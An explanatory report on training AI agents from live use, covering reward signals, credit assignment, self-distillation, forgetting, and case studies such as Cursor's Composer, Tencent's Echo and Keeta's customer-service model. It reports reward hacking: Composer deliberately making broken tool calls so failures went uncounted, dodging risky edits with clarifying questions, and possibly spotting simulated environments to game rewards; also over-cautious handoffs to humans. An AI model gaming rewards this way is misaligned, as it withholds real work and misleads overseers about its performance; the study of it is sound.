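The developer needs a log of every action the agent took, along with the exact text the agent could read before each action, because training has to put the model back in the same position. Some of the log isn't useful for training. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents while people use them. It trains only on an agent's main replies and tool results, and leaves out housekeeping such as tidying its memory. Events missing from the log are harder to deal with. If the finance officer phoned the supplier in week six and got the credit that way, the log contains only an email, a long silence and a success, and training on it would wrongly attribute the success to the email.

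Next, the developer needs a signal of success. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists some that organisations already produce: whether a customer accepted the solution, whether a worker edited the draft before sending it, and whether the result passed a compliance check. The officer's edit is an unusually good signal because it shows what she wanted instead. An approval without edits is weaker, since she may not have read the draft carefully.

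The two sides of a dispute also want different outcomes. If the agent had paid the full 18,000, the supplier would have sent a delighted reply, and a program that looks for pleased replies would have counted the case as a success. A model trained on that signal could learn to give in to suppliers. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the developer wanted the signal to measure.

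Even with a good signal, the agent took perhaps twenty actions, and the signal may cover all of them at once. Working out which actions deserve the credit or the blame is called credit assignment. A common reinforcement learning method for language models, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), handles it by repetition. The model attempts the same task, say, 16 times. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

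A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_16) / 16

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. This also makes sensible steps in a failed attempt less likely, but over many groups, the steps that help appear more often in successful attempts.

This works well for code, because each attempt can have its own copy of the program. But the agency can't send the supplier 16 different emails about one invoice to find out which works best. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, start from the same difficulty, which is that an agent meets each real situation once and nobody can reset it. Their system stores past attempts and reuses them for several updates, which gets more out of each one but doesn't reveal what a different email would have achieved. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning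 on the job*, thinks this difficulty explains much of AI's slow progress at operating ordinary websites. It's easy to check whether an order went through, but a shop will block a thousand agents practising on its checkout.

The developer then updates the weights, or often only a small set of extra weights called an adapter, and tests the result. The tests have to cover more than invoices, since the update may have changed other behaviour. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. Benchmark reports, integration tests, outside approvals and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, all apply to the old weights. A developer that releases a new version every few months has time to repeat these checks, but its customers face the old mistakes until the next release. A developer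 that updates every day has to automate the checks or skip some.

### Notes or weights?

Without waiting for a new version, the agency's agent could store a note that this supplier gets no money until the credit arrives, and read the note at the next dispute. This local learning can start after a single example.

Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent improves when it writes notes for itself, using a memory system made by their own company. The agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, and the rules it needed were scattered over about 700 policy documents. It attempted each task four times, with the other tasks in between, and wrote itself a rule after each attempt, while the model's weights stayed fixed. When the agent learned only whether it had been right, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without notes. When it also received the correct sequence of actions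 after a failure, the ratio rose to 2.6, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without notes never solved. The test conditions were favorable, because the feedback on whether it had succeeded was always correct and the same tasks were repeated, so the gains partly measure whether the agent remembered the answer.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, giving a model with 9 billion weights a series of related tasks in each of four settings: a code library, a set of file apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so only experience from earlier tasks could help.

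| What the agent could learn from | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weight updates by GRPO | 37.0% |
| Past attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context, plus GRPO | 51.6% |

Context did best on its own, as one would expect when an agent stays in one place and sees a few dozen tasks. But on the database, agents with past attempts in context increasingly submitted repairs without running any queries to check them. Adding GRPO brought the checking back. An invoice agent that has seen forty accurate delivery notes might similarly stop opening them.

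Notes also accumulate, so Microsoft's *EvoLib* merges similar notes into more general ones and gives more weight to those that later prove useful. In Microsoft's tests, this worked better than storing and retrieving past attempts. A developer could also share notes between customers without changing the model's weights. When Tablan and colleagues let each of two models read the notes the other had written, both did better than without notes. However, shared notes would need the same permission as shared logs, and a customer reading them could find its own supplier's name.

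Changing the weights has a different drawback. All of a model's skills use the same weights, so an adjustment that improves its work on invoices may damage something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures it by training a model on K tasks in sequence and testing it on all of them after each stage. If R(i, k) is the accuracy on task k after stage i, the average change in the earlier tasks is

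BWT = [1 / (K − 1)] · Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

BWT stands for backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. A model that got 80 per cent of invoices right just after training on them, and 65 per cent after further training on recruitment, would contribute −15 points to the sum.

In that study, a model with 8 billion weights learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. One method changed only the model's instructions. It improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that improvement during the biology stage, so forgetting can happen even when the weights stay the same. Fallah and colleagues also found less forgetting with weight updates than with context, on the one adversarial task they tried. A form of self-distillation best preserved all three skills, but distillation methods were poor at replacing facts that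 had changed. If the finance officer retires, somebody can delete the note about her phone call, whereas a model with her rule in its weights may keep recommending the call. Reinforcement learning was better at updating changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards, which are common in an office.

### Imitating the corrected result

The most direct way to put the invoice into the weights is to train the model to write what the officer wrote. Let x be everything the agent could read and y* the corrected approval, made up of tokens y*_1, y*_2 and so on. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

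L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

Here π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token, and y*_<t is the part of the corrected text before token t. The developer doesn't need a reward signal or a judgement about which step went wrong.

The correction may not include the reason. The officer withheld the payment because of this supplier's habits, but a model that sees only the edited form could learn to withhold every disputed payment, even from suppliers who would take offence. Imitation also gives the invoice number and the greeting the same importance as the decision. Patel makes a related objection to training on whole transcripts: people get better at their jobs by keeping a few insights rather than by memorising each day word for word.

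Most logs contain only what the model wrote, with no corrected version. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried imitating such answers as a check on their own method. The scores of a model with 4 billion weights fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Some of the answers came from an older and weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The result is a good reason not to imitate raw logs, but the experiment did not test imitating careful corrections.

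### Inferring a reward from what happens next

Reinforcement learning can use a log that has no corrected answer, provided something supplies a reward. In OpenClaw-RL, a second model acts as a judge. It reads an action and what followed, such as a user's reply or an error message, and votes +1, 0 or −1. The system collects several votes and uses the majority as the reward. If the officer replies that the agent should have checked the delivery note first, the judge would presumably vote −1 on the step she criticized, and the reward would be available without a nine-week wait.

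Where a task also has an outcome that a program can check, Wang and colleagues add the average of the m votes on each step to the outcome o:

reward for a step = o + (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m) / m

In their tests, an agent that solves mathematics problems with software tools scored 0.25 with this method, up from 0.19 with outcomes alone. The score of an agent that operates a graphical interface rose from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks from its training set.

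A vote of −1 doesn't show what the agent should have done. So when a reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. This second part is a form of self-distillation. Wang and colleagues call the full method hybrid, and it adds the two losses with equal weight.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three users simulated by a language model, all working on school mathematics. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases like "well done!". The trained model had 4 billion weights. They counted how many sessions it needed before its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. For comparison, they also ran Mem0 and Cognee, two products that store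 what they learn outside the weights.

| Method | Sessions, each user separately | Sessions, one model for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Inferred reward only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee | 15.1 | 14.9 |

The hybrid method was no faster than stored notes with a single user, but when three users shared a model, it needed about a third fewer sessions than with one, while the products that stored notes hardly improved. This small example of pooled training is the part of the result that best supports the reply from deployment. But the three users' goals were closely connected, since the student's homework went to the assistant for grading and then to the teacher for comment, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why pooling helped. The preferences were also about length and tone, which a model can pick up without learning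 anything about an institution.

### Teaching the model what it understood afterwards

If the agent reads the officer's message that nothing goes out until the credit arrives, it will probably write a correct approval on its second try. Self-distillation trains it to write one on its first try, before it has seen her message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues take three pieces from each log: the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). They run the same model over the answer twice, once with x alone and once with o added as a guide. At every position i in the answer, each run gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss adds up the differences:

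L(θ) = Σ_i KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The bar over the second π means that the version that has seen the user's message stays fixed during the update, so only the version without the message moves. In practice they use a simpler calculation that gives the same update on average. Each token in the answer gets its own advantage:

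A_i = log [ π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Suppose the word "now" in "pay 15,000 dollars now" had a probability of 0.40 in the first run and 0.04 once the officer's message was added to the context. Its advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the word much less likely there. The supplier's name is equally probable in both runs, so its advantage is near zero. The method assigns credit word by word, without a separate judge or repeated attempts. Irrelevant replies usually have little effect. In one example, a user asked for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the advantages for the words in the email were all close to zero.

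For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They started with a selected subset, about 3 per cent of the collection, in which users had given signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for changes. Leaving out conversations with no second user message gave them 14,000 conversations and around 50,000 sets of x, y and o. They then repeated the training on a random sample of the same size. These are the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

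| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they come from ordinary, unlabelled conversations, and training on the selected ones didn't make the model noticeably worse at anything. Results varied between models. A 4-billion-weight version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on the hard prompts, while two models from another family gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark. The method also worked even though other models had written the answers, which made the loss only an approximation, and this is encouraging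 for a developer with old logs.

With simulated users, the same method adapted the model to a preference for short, casual answers within about 50 exchanges. On agent tasks, though, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that using self-distillation alone lowered success in the file apps from 57.7 to 44.8 per cent. They suggest that the version of the model with extra information has less need to explore, so the version without it learns to skip exploring too. For example, a model that has been told the warehouse counted 50 readers doesn't need to open the delivery note, and a model trained to act like it may not open the note even when it hasn't been given the count.

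Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, distil general lessons instead of single replies. The model first reads logs of its own attempts and writes down what it has learned. Training then moves the model without these lessons towards a frozen copy that can read them. With e for the lessons and |y| for the number of tokens in the answer, the loss for one answer is

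L(θ) = (1 / |y|) · Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x, y_<t) )

The improved model goes back to work, produces new logs, and the cycle repeats. No step requires a reward or a human label.

Dong and colleagues tried this on two text games with the rules removed. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of nine squares, two of which are holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. A model with 4 billion weights won 7.5 per cent of its Sokoban games before any learning. It won 10.9 per cent with raw logs in its context, but only 7.8 per cent after the logs were trained into its weights. With written lessons instead of logs, it won 18.2 per cent with the lessons in context and 21.4 per cent after training. On Frozen Lake, a smaller model went from 7.3 to 31.1 per cent with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7 per cent with lessons from a larger model's games. The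 smaller model also kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions. That ability declined when Dong and colleagues instead trained it to copy answers that the frozen model had written with the lessons in its context.

The model wrote its lessons after 15 to 50 games, but each round of training used another 1,280 or 6,400 games, a large number for a board with nine squares. Those further games only had to supply situations for practising the lessons, so nobody had to record who won. If the same were true of invoices, a developer could extract lessons from a few dozen disputes with known outcomes and have the model practise them on thousands of disputes whose outcomes are unknown. The previous section's rough estimate of usable tasks would then be too low, because it counted only tasks with a visible outcome.

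### Late outcomes, mistaken users and local facts

In all of these experiments, feedback arrived during the task or immediately after it. The credit for the ticket readers took nine weeks, by which time the agency and the supplier had exchanged many other messages and the developer might have replaced the model. The eventual outcome could be added to the log for the model to reread with its old email, but the model would still have to work out whether the email had made any difference. Patel gives harder cases, such as winning a lawsuit or an election, where the result takes months or years and nobody can rerun the events with one action changed. Training on quick signals alone could do harm. For example, the model could learn from the officer's thanks for promptly paying 15,000 dollars, even if the agency never recovered the other 3,000 dollars in goods or credit that it wanted settled.

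The simulated users could not be wrong, because the researchers defined success as satisfying them, but real officers misremember contracts. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method pushes the model towards whatever the user in the conversation wants. If the model defers to an officer's mistake after reading her message, it would therefore learn to make that mistake before she asks. Pooling feedback from many offices would average out random errors but not errors that officers share. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model. They suggest that the prompt containing the user's message should also include principles for interpreting feedback. A supplier who knew that the agency's agents learn from replies would have a financial reason to write misleading ones.

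Facts that only one organisation's logs contain are the hardest case for pooled training. Dong and colleagues told their model to write generally useful lessons, rather than lessons for the current board only, and tested it on new boards with the same rules. Under that instruction, the model should leave out the supplier's habit of going quiet. The three users in OpenClaw-RL asked for different kinds of work, so the model could tell from the request whose preferences applied. None of the pooled experiments had two users who make the same request at the same time and need opposite answers, although ten thousand offices processing invoices would constantly produce such pairs. A model trained on offices that need opposite answers would probably adopt the more common practice unless something in its context identified the office. According to Patel, products that already learn from live use,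 such as the code editor Cursor, have had to learn the same thing from everyone.

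## What has training on live use achieved so far?

The most detailed public accounts come from code editors. Cursor, which makes one, has trained two models on what its users do. The older model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change to the code and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

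Cursor rewards the model for suggestions that users accept and penalises it for those they ignore. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length. The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects the reactions and trains again. In 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

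The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both figures have the same baseline, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 out of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, still accept about 30, and ignore 49 instead of 70. The model mostly learned when to show nothing, which is a real improvement for anyone trying to concentrate.

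A high acceptance rate can also mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. A suggested closing bracket is easy to accept but saves only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters programmers keep.

### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's other model, is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live sessions. Developers usually train such agents in simulated programming environments, which reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Another drawback, according to Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, is that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and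 then tries tricks to get a better reward (Sequoia Capital podcast, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*).

In each round of live training, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. Each round takes about five hours. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions.

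Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. With so many users, differences of 2 or 3 per cent could easily be real rather than due to chance, but they are small. The largest change was in response time, which has little to do with how well the agent understands an organisation.

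Live training also produced two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor initially discarded sessions in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, for instance with a malformed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor corrected this by keeping those sessions and treating the broken calls as bad examples.

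In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. This was harder to spot because such questions are often the right thing to do, so no single session would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed because its monitoring showed Composer editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

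Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A simulation reports a higher score, while real users want their work done and object when it isn't. But users can object only to what they notice, and in the second case monitoring caught the problem rather than user complaints. An agent that files purchase requests, and loses points whenever the finance officer rejects one, might learn to ask for another supporting document every time a request looked doubtful, and the newcomer at the transport agency might well mistake this for thoroughness.

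Composer's abilities also seem to come only partly from live use. Cursor built Composer 2 by training an open model further, first on a very large amount of code and then on simulated sessions. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists two changes to the training for its successor, Composer 2.5: written feedback alongside the rewards, and 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

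### Learning from the code that users keep

A click on "accept" shows that a suggestion was good enough, but doesn't show what the programmer would have preferred. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a completion model on the code that programmers ended up with. (They are a different group from the one that ran the text-game experiments.) For each request, their system records the code just before and just after the cursor. When the programmer changes that surrounding code or moves to another file, the system takes the code now between those two pieces as the answer that the model should have given.

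This raw answer is often too long, because the programmer may have gone on to write three more functions. A larger language model cuts it to one sensible step, and further checks remove errors, passwords and personal data. The model being trained then learns to imitate the cleaned-up answers. About one in eleven of these is empty, which teaches the model to sometimes suggest nothing.

More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the product every day, making an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on a fixed set of 50,000 curated examples, which is less than 2 per cent of the number of requests made in a day. They report the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that programmers adopt, and the generation rate, which is the share of all code that the AI wrote.

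| Users and measure | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained with Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff, acceptance rate | 25.7% | 35.7% |
| Tencent Cloud staff, generation rate | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Outside users, acceptance rate | 25.01% | 37.55% |
| Outside users, generation rate | 36.05% | 40.58% |

The figures for staff cover five months, during which the team kept changing how it extracted, shortened, checked and mixed the examples. Dong and colleagues report no comparison group that kept the old model throughout, so changes in the staff or their projects may have contributed to the rise. If the training set stayed at 50,000 examples, the rise came mainly from better processing rather than from accumulating more experience.

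For outside users, the paper compares the old model with the Echo model but doesn't explain how users were assigned to each or whether both ran at the same time. Acceptance rose in every programming language listed, by between about 10 points (Java) and 17 points (Python). The versions for inside and outside users record use differently, so comparing before and after within each group is more reliable than comparing the two groups.

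The rate at which staff accepted the model's suggestions grew by 39 per cent relative to its starting level, while the AI's share of the code grew by only 9 per cent. If the programmers wrote about as much code as before, the model must have made fewer or shorter suggestions. Part of the gain in acceptance therefore seems to come from suggesting less, as with Tab.

The study's most informative result is that outside users gained at least as much as Tencent Cloud's staff, 12.5 points compared with 10. A model that had picked up the company's own conventions should have helped its staff most. Because of the differences in recording, the extra 2.5 points are weak evidence that outsiders gained more, but there is no sign of an advantage for staff. Dong and colleagues conclude that the model learned something general about what programmers intend, which seems right. They also suggest that live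 use gives access to the unpublished knowledge inside firms, which may be true, but the gain they measured didn't depend on knowing Tencent. Some of that gain may have come from the larger model that trimmed the answers, since programmers can check a suggestion of sensible length more quickly.

The experiment is also limited in scale and difficulty. The model has 6.7 billion weights, and it completes code in a single step, by reading the surrounding text and writing a few lines. A frontier model might already be able to do much of what this one learned to do. An agent's longer task would also raise the problem of credit assignment, which a single-step task avoids.

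Dong and colleagues also tested whether more experience helps. They trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples and measured BLEU, a score for how closely a model's text matches a reference text. The score rose with the amount of data, with some outliers, and didn't level off. They take this to mean that experience can keep improving a model without a foreseeable limit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a less than sevenfold range of data in one language, especially as they didn't test whether users accepted more suggestions. The reference code may not be ideal either, since Dong and colleagues warn that the code a developer leaves behind can be a quick hack.

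### Customer service

Outside programming, the fullest account comes from Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to replace GPT-5.4 in Keeta's customer service with a cheaper model of 31 billion weights. The researchers first trained the smaller model on past conversations. Once it began serving real customers, they used its mistakes to train five further versions.

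To find those mistakes, a frontier model from outside the company inspected conversations around the clock, without being told which model had produced them, and an independent reviewer checked its findings. The next step was to decide whether the model was at fault or something else, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous procedure. If the model was at fault, the system cut the conversation off at the first wrong decision, and the frontier model wrote a small correction using only what was known at that moment. The smaller model then learned from the correction by self-distillation.

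In one confirmed failure, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed. She named the restaurant, but the model looked up her order from a different one. When she corrected it, the model acknowledged the mistake but showed her a card with the same wrong order. Someone with no inside knowledge of Keeta could see what went wrong, but it was not obvious whether to blame the model, because the tool that looks up orders had also returned the wrong one.

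The table follows the model through its versions. A bad case is a conversation in which the inspection confirmed an error.

| Version | Bad cases | Simulated tasks completed | Satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning from live use | 6.42% | 93.00% | −4.57 points |
| After update 1 | 4.35% | 93.12% | −8.02 |
| After update 2 | 4.72% | 94.58% | −4.87 |
| After update 3 | 4.47% | 95.30% | −3.13 |
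| After update 4 | 4.11% | 95.17% | +0.34 |
| After update 5 | 1.97% | 94.10% | +1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.80% | |

The first two measures come from 559 simulated conversations. Satisfaction comes from ratings by real customers, some of whom GPT-5.4 served during the same weeks. This is a better comparison than Tencent's, because whatever else changed at Keeta affected both models. The last two differences in satisfaction could be due to chance (p = 0.85 and p = 0.47), so Jiang and colleagues claim only that their model caught up with GPT-5.4. The final bad-case rate amounts to 11 conversations, and they chose that version from four candidates compared on the same simulated cases, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

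Complete replacement would cut Keeta's cost per service order by 70.5 per cent. The experiment shows that live use can bring a mid-sized model up to the level of a frontier model in one narrow job, but it doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain from the same experience.

The results depended heavily on the training method. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the corrections directly, it broke down and called tools without stopping. When they trained it to prefer the correction to the original mistake, it handed customers to a human at the first opportunity. That version completed only 15.1 per cent of the simulated tasks. Because it made so few decisions, its bad-case rate was 1.88 per cent, lower than that of the version they released, and a company that tracked only errors would have judged it the best model so far.

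They also decided against using customer satisfaction as a reward. Most customers never leave a rating, and those who do may be rating a late courier or the food. An agent trained on these ratings would be rewarded or penalized for things it didn't control.

Keeta keeps its own rules out of the model's weights as far as possible. It puts its current procedures in the model's context, where it can change them at any time. The training examples come from periods with different procedures, and each correction follows the rules in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whatever procedure is in its context. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether mixing versions in this way works. When a failure shows that the model lacked knowledge, they recommend other remedies, such as having staff edit the procedure. At the transport agency, this would mean adding a line to the instructions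 about the finance officer's phone call, which is local learning.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support workers gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases alongside their normal work. They chose between two drafted replies, said whether they would use one and why, and judged the documents that the system had found. They also flagged missing knowledge, including good practices that nobody had recorded. Reviewers preferred the retrained model's replies in 60 per cent of comparisons and the old model's in 33 per cent, and workers' use of the model's replies rose by 4.5 per cent after retraining.

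Annotating past records, the older method, achieved much of the benefit of collecting judgements during live work. It raised a helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.691, while live annotation raised it to 0.713. Live collection also shortened the time between updates from three months to weeks.

In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, timing made little difference to most of the workers' judgements, but it mattered when they flagged missing knowledge. Notes they wrote during the conversation passed a consistency check 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for notes written afterwards. Perhaps people quickly forget which unwritten knowledge they have just used. Zhao and colleagues didn't let a language model propose these flags, because they thought the job required too much operational nuance. If they are right, developers can't recover this knowledge just by collecting more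 logs, and someone has to ask the workers for it, preferably right away.

Trials in online shopping have been larger, but they provide less evidence about training. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports that a new version of a digital sales presenter increased visits to product pages in a test on nearly two million visitors to Taobao Live. The test compared two complete systems, so the model's share of the improvement is unknown. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes a system that adjusts product recommendations and stores its experience as memories. It raised clicks by about half a per cent in a month-long test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the evidence from older commercial uses of reinforcement learning also concerns specific, closely measured components of existing systems. None of these systems negotiates contracts, moves budgets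 or manages staff, so they offer little direct evidence about the work that matters most for gaining power.

### Why programming came first

Programmers give feedback almost immediately. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. The credit for the transport agency's ticket readers took nine weeks. A developer that waited that long for outcomes before each update could make five or six updates a year, whereas Cursor can make four a day.

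Programmers' feedback is also plentiful and easy to record. They react in the same editor that made the suggestion, and the company that trains the model often owns the editor. The finished code more or less contains the correct answer. Part of a purchase, by contrast, may happen by phone and leave no record. Keeta had a record of all its conversations but still needed a frontier model and a reviewer to establish that something had gone wrong.

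Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on programming to become less frequent as agents work alone for hours, but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of one edit. That would make programming a little more like office work, and Cursor's progress with longer tasks should be an early sign of whether training can work with slower feedback.

### Institutional experience or a better fit?

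Most of these gains come from a better fit between a model and a product. Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and the Tencent model probably learned some of this too. Keeta's model made fewer mistakes when following procedures it had already been given. These skills are useful, but a new employee who had learned only this much would still not know about the phone call.

The line between fit and institutional experience isn't sharp, though. A programming team may keep an edit because it matches the team's unwritten conventions, so Composer's 2.28 per cent could include some local knowledge. Composer has also clearly learned one environment that resembles an organisation, which is Cursor itself. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that some of the editor's tools are hard to describe in words, and that training can build the best way of using them into the model. He thinks the model could use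 them properly even without its written instructions. This is close to tacit knowledge, and it suggests that weights can hold such knowledge when a model gets enough practice in one environment. But finance departments don't share the same habits in the way that Cursor's users share the same tools.

A developer could test for local knowledge directly by training a model on sessions from one company, then measuring the improvement there and at comparable companies at the same time and in the same way. A larger improvement at the first company would suggest that the model had learned something about that company. Tencent's experiment comes closest to this test and showed no such difference. Cursor says it is exploring how to tailor Composer to individual organisations but has not reported results.

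Keeta's experiment weakens one of the sceptics' objections, that models need thousands of examples of everything. The last update used only 280 corrections. Before training, the team removed near-duplicates, typically keeping at most two examples of some repeated failures and five of others. The earlier rough estimate of ten thousand examples per type of task now looks too high for a model that is already fairly good at the job. By Keeta's standard, even five contested budget transfers a year might teach a model something. But Keeta could write its corrections because a procedure specified what the model should have done. After a contested budget transfer, the people involved may still disagree about which move decided the outcome, in which case nobody can write the correction.

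## Does experience from many institutions help in a new one?

Suppose a developer has trained a model on purchasing records from 1,000 organisations, 40 of them transport agencies. An agent running on that model now starts work at a 1,001st organisation, the newcomer's regional office, whose records the developer has never had.

What agents learn about purchasing can be divided into three kinds of knowledge. General knowledge applies in most organisations. For example, requests with vague justifications get sent back, people who appear nowhere on the form can hold up a request, and approvals slow down towards the end of the budget year. Sectoral knowledge applies in one industry or one type of agency. A public transport agency, for instance, usually has to collect several quotes and be ready for a complaint from a losing bidder. Office-specific knowledge applies in a single office, and in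 this case includes the finance officer's phone call, the director's distrust of software suppliers and the September rule.

The 1,000 organisations can teach the model most of the general knowledge, and the 40 transport agencies can teach it some of the sectoral knowledge. Neither group can teach it the September rule, and their habits could mislead it. If requests in most offices go through until early November, a model that follows the usual pattern would file the licence request in October, and the newcomer wouldn't get her software until January.

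A larger pool wouldn't solve this, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose transport agencies take 30 days on average to approve a purchase, and the averages of individual agencies vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 12 days. A model that has learnt from n agencies, and predicts their overall average for a new one, will typically be wrong by

12 · √(1 + 1/n) days

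The prediction error is 12.15 days with 40 agencies and 12.00 days with 4,000, so experience from 100 times as many agencies reduces the error by about three and a half hours.

Now suppose the agent makes m requests at the new office, and the times for these also vary with a standard deviation of 12 days. The best estimate of the office's average gives the local requests a weight w:

estimate = w · (average of the m local requests) + (1 − w) · 30, where w = m / (m + v/u)

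Here u is the variance between offices (12 squared) and v is the variance between requests within one office. They are equal in this example, so after three requests w is 0.75. The typical error has then fallen to 6 days, a far larger reduction than 3,960 additional agencies provide.

The pool still matters, because an agent can learn u, which measures how much offices differ, only from experience of many offices. Offices hardly differ on the need for a signature, so u is close to zero there and the agent should treat one odd case as an accident. If they differ a lot, as with unwritten deadlines, it should take the first local sign seriously. A person who has worked for only one other employer has much less evidence of how much offices differ.

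### Pizza shops and operating theatres

Management researchers have studied how far experience carries over between human organisations. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) tracked 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania weekly for a year and a half. The stores belonged to the same franchise but had ten different owners. As the stores gained experience, the cost of making each pizza fell significantly. Stores also benefited from the experience of other stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners.

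This is more encouraging for the reply from deployment than it may sound. If a trick for saving cheese works in an owner's other stores, it isn't tied to one oven or one crew, and it would probably work for the other nine owners too, who may just not have heard of it. A shared model could pass it on if the owner who discovered it let the developer use the records. But an owner's stores may have things in common that other owners' stores don't share, in which case the trick would be less useful elsewhere. Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, ownership, and experience*, likewise expected individual owners' knowledge to be tacit and mainly useful nearby. They expected the franchise company's knowledge to be useful further away because such companies usually write down what they have learnt.

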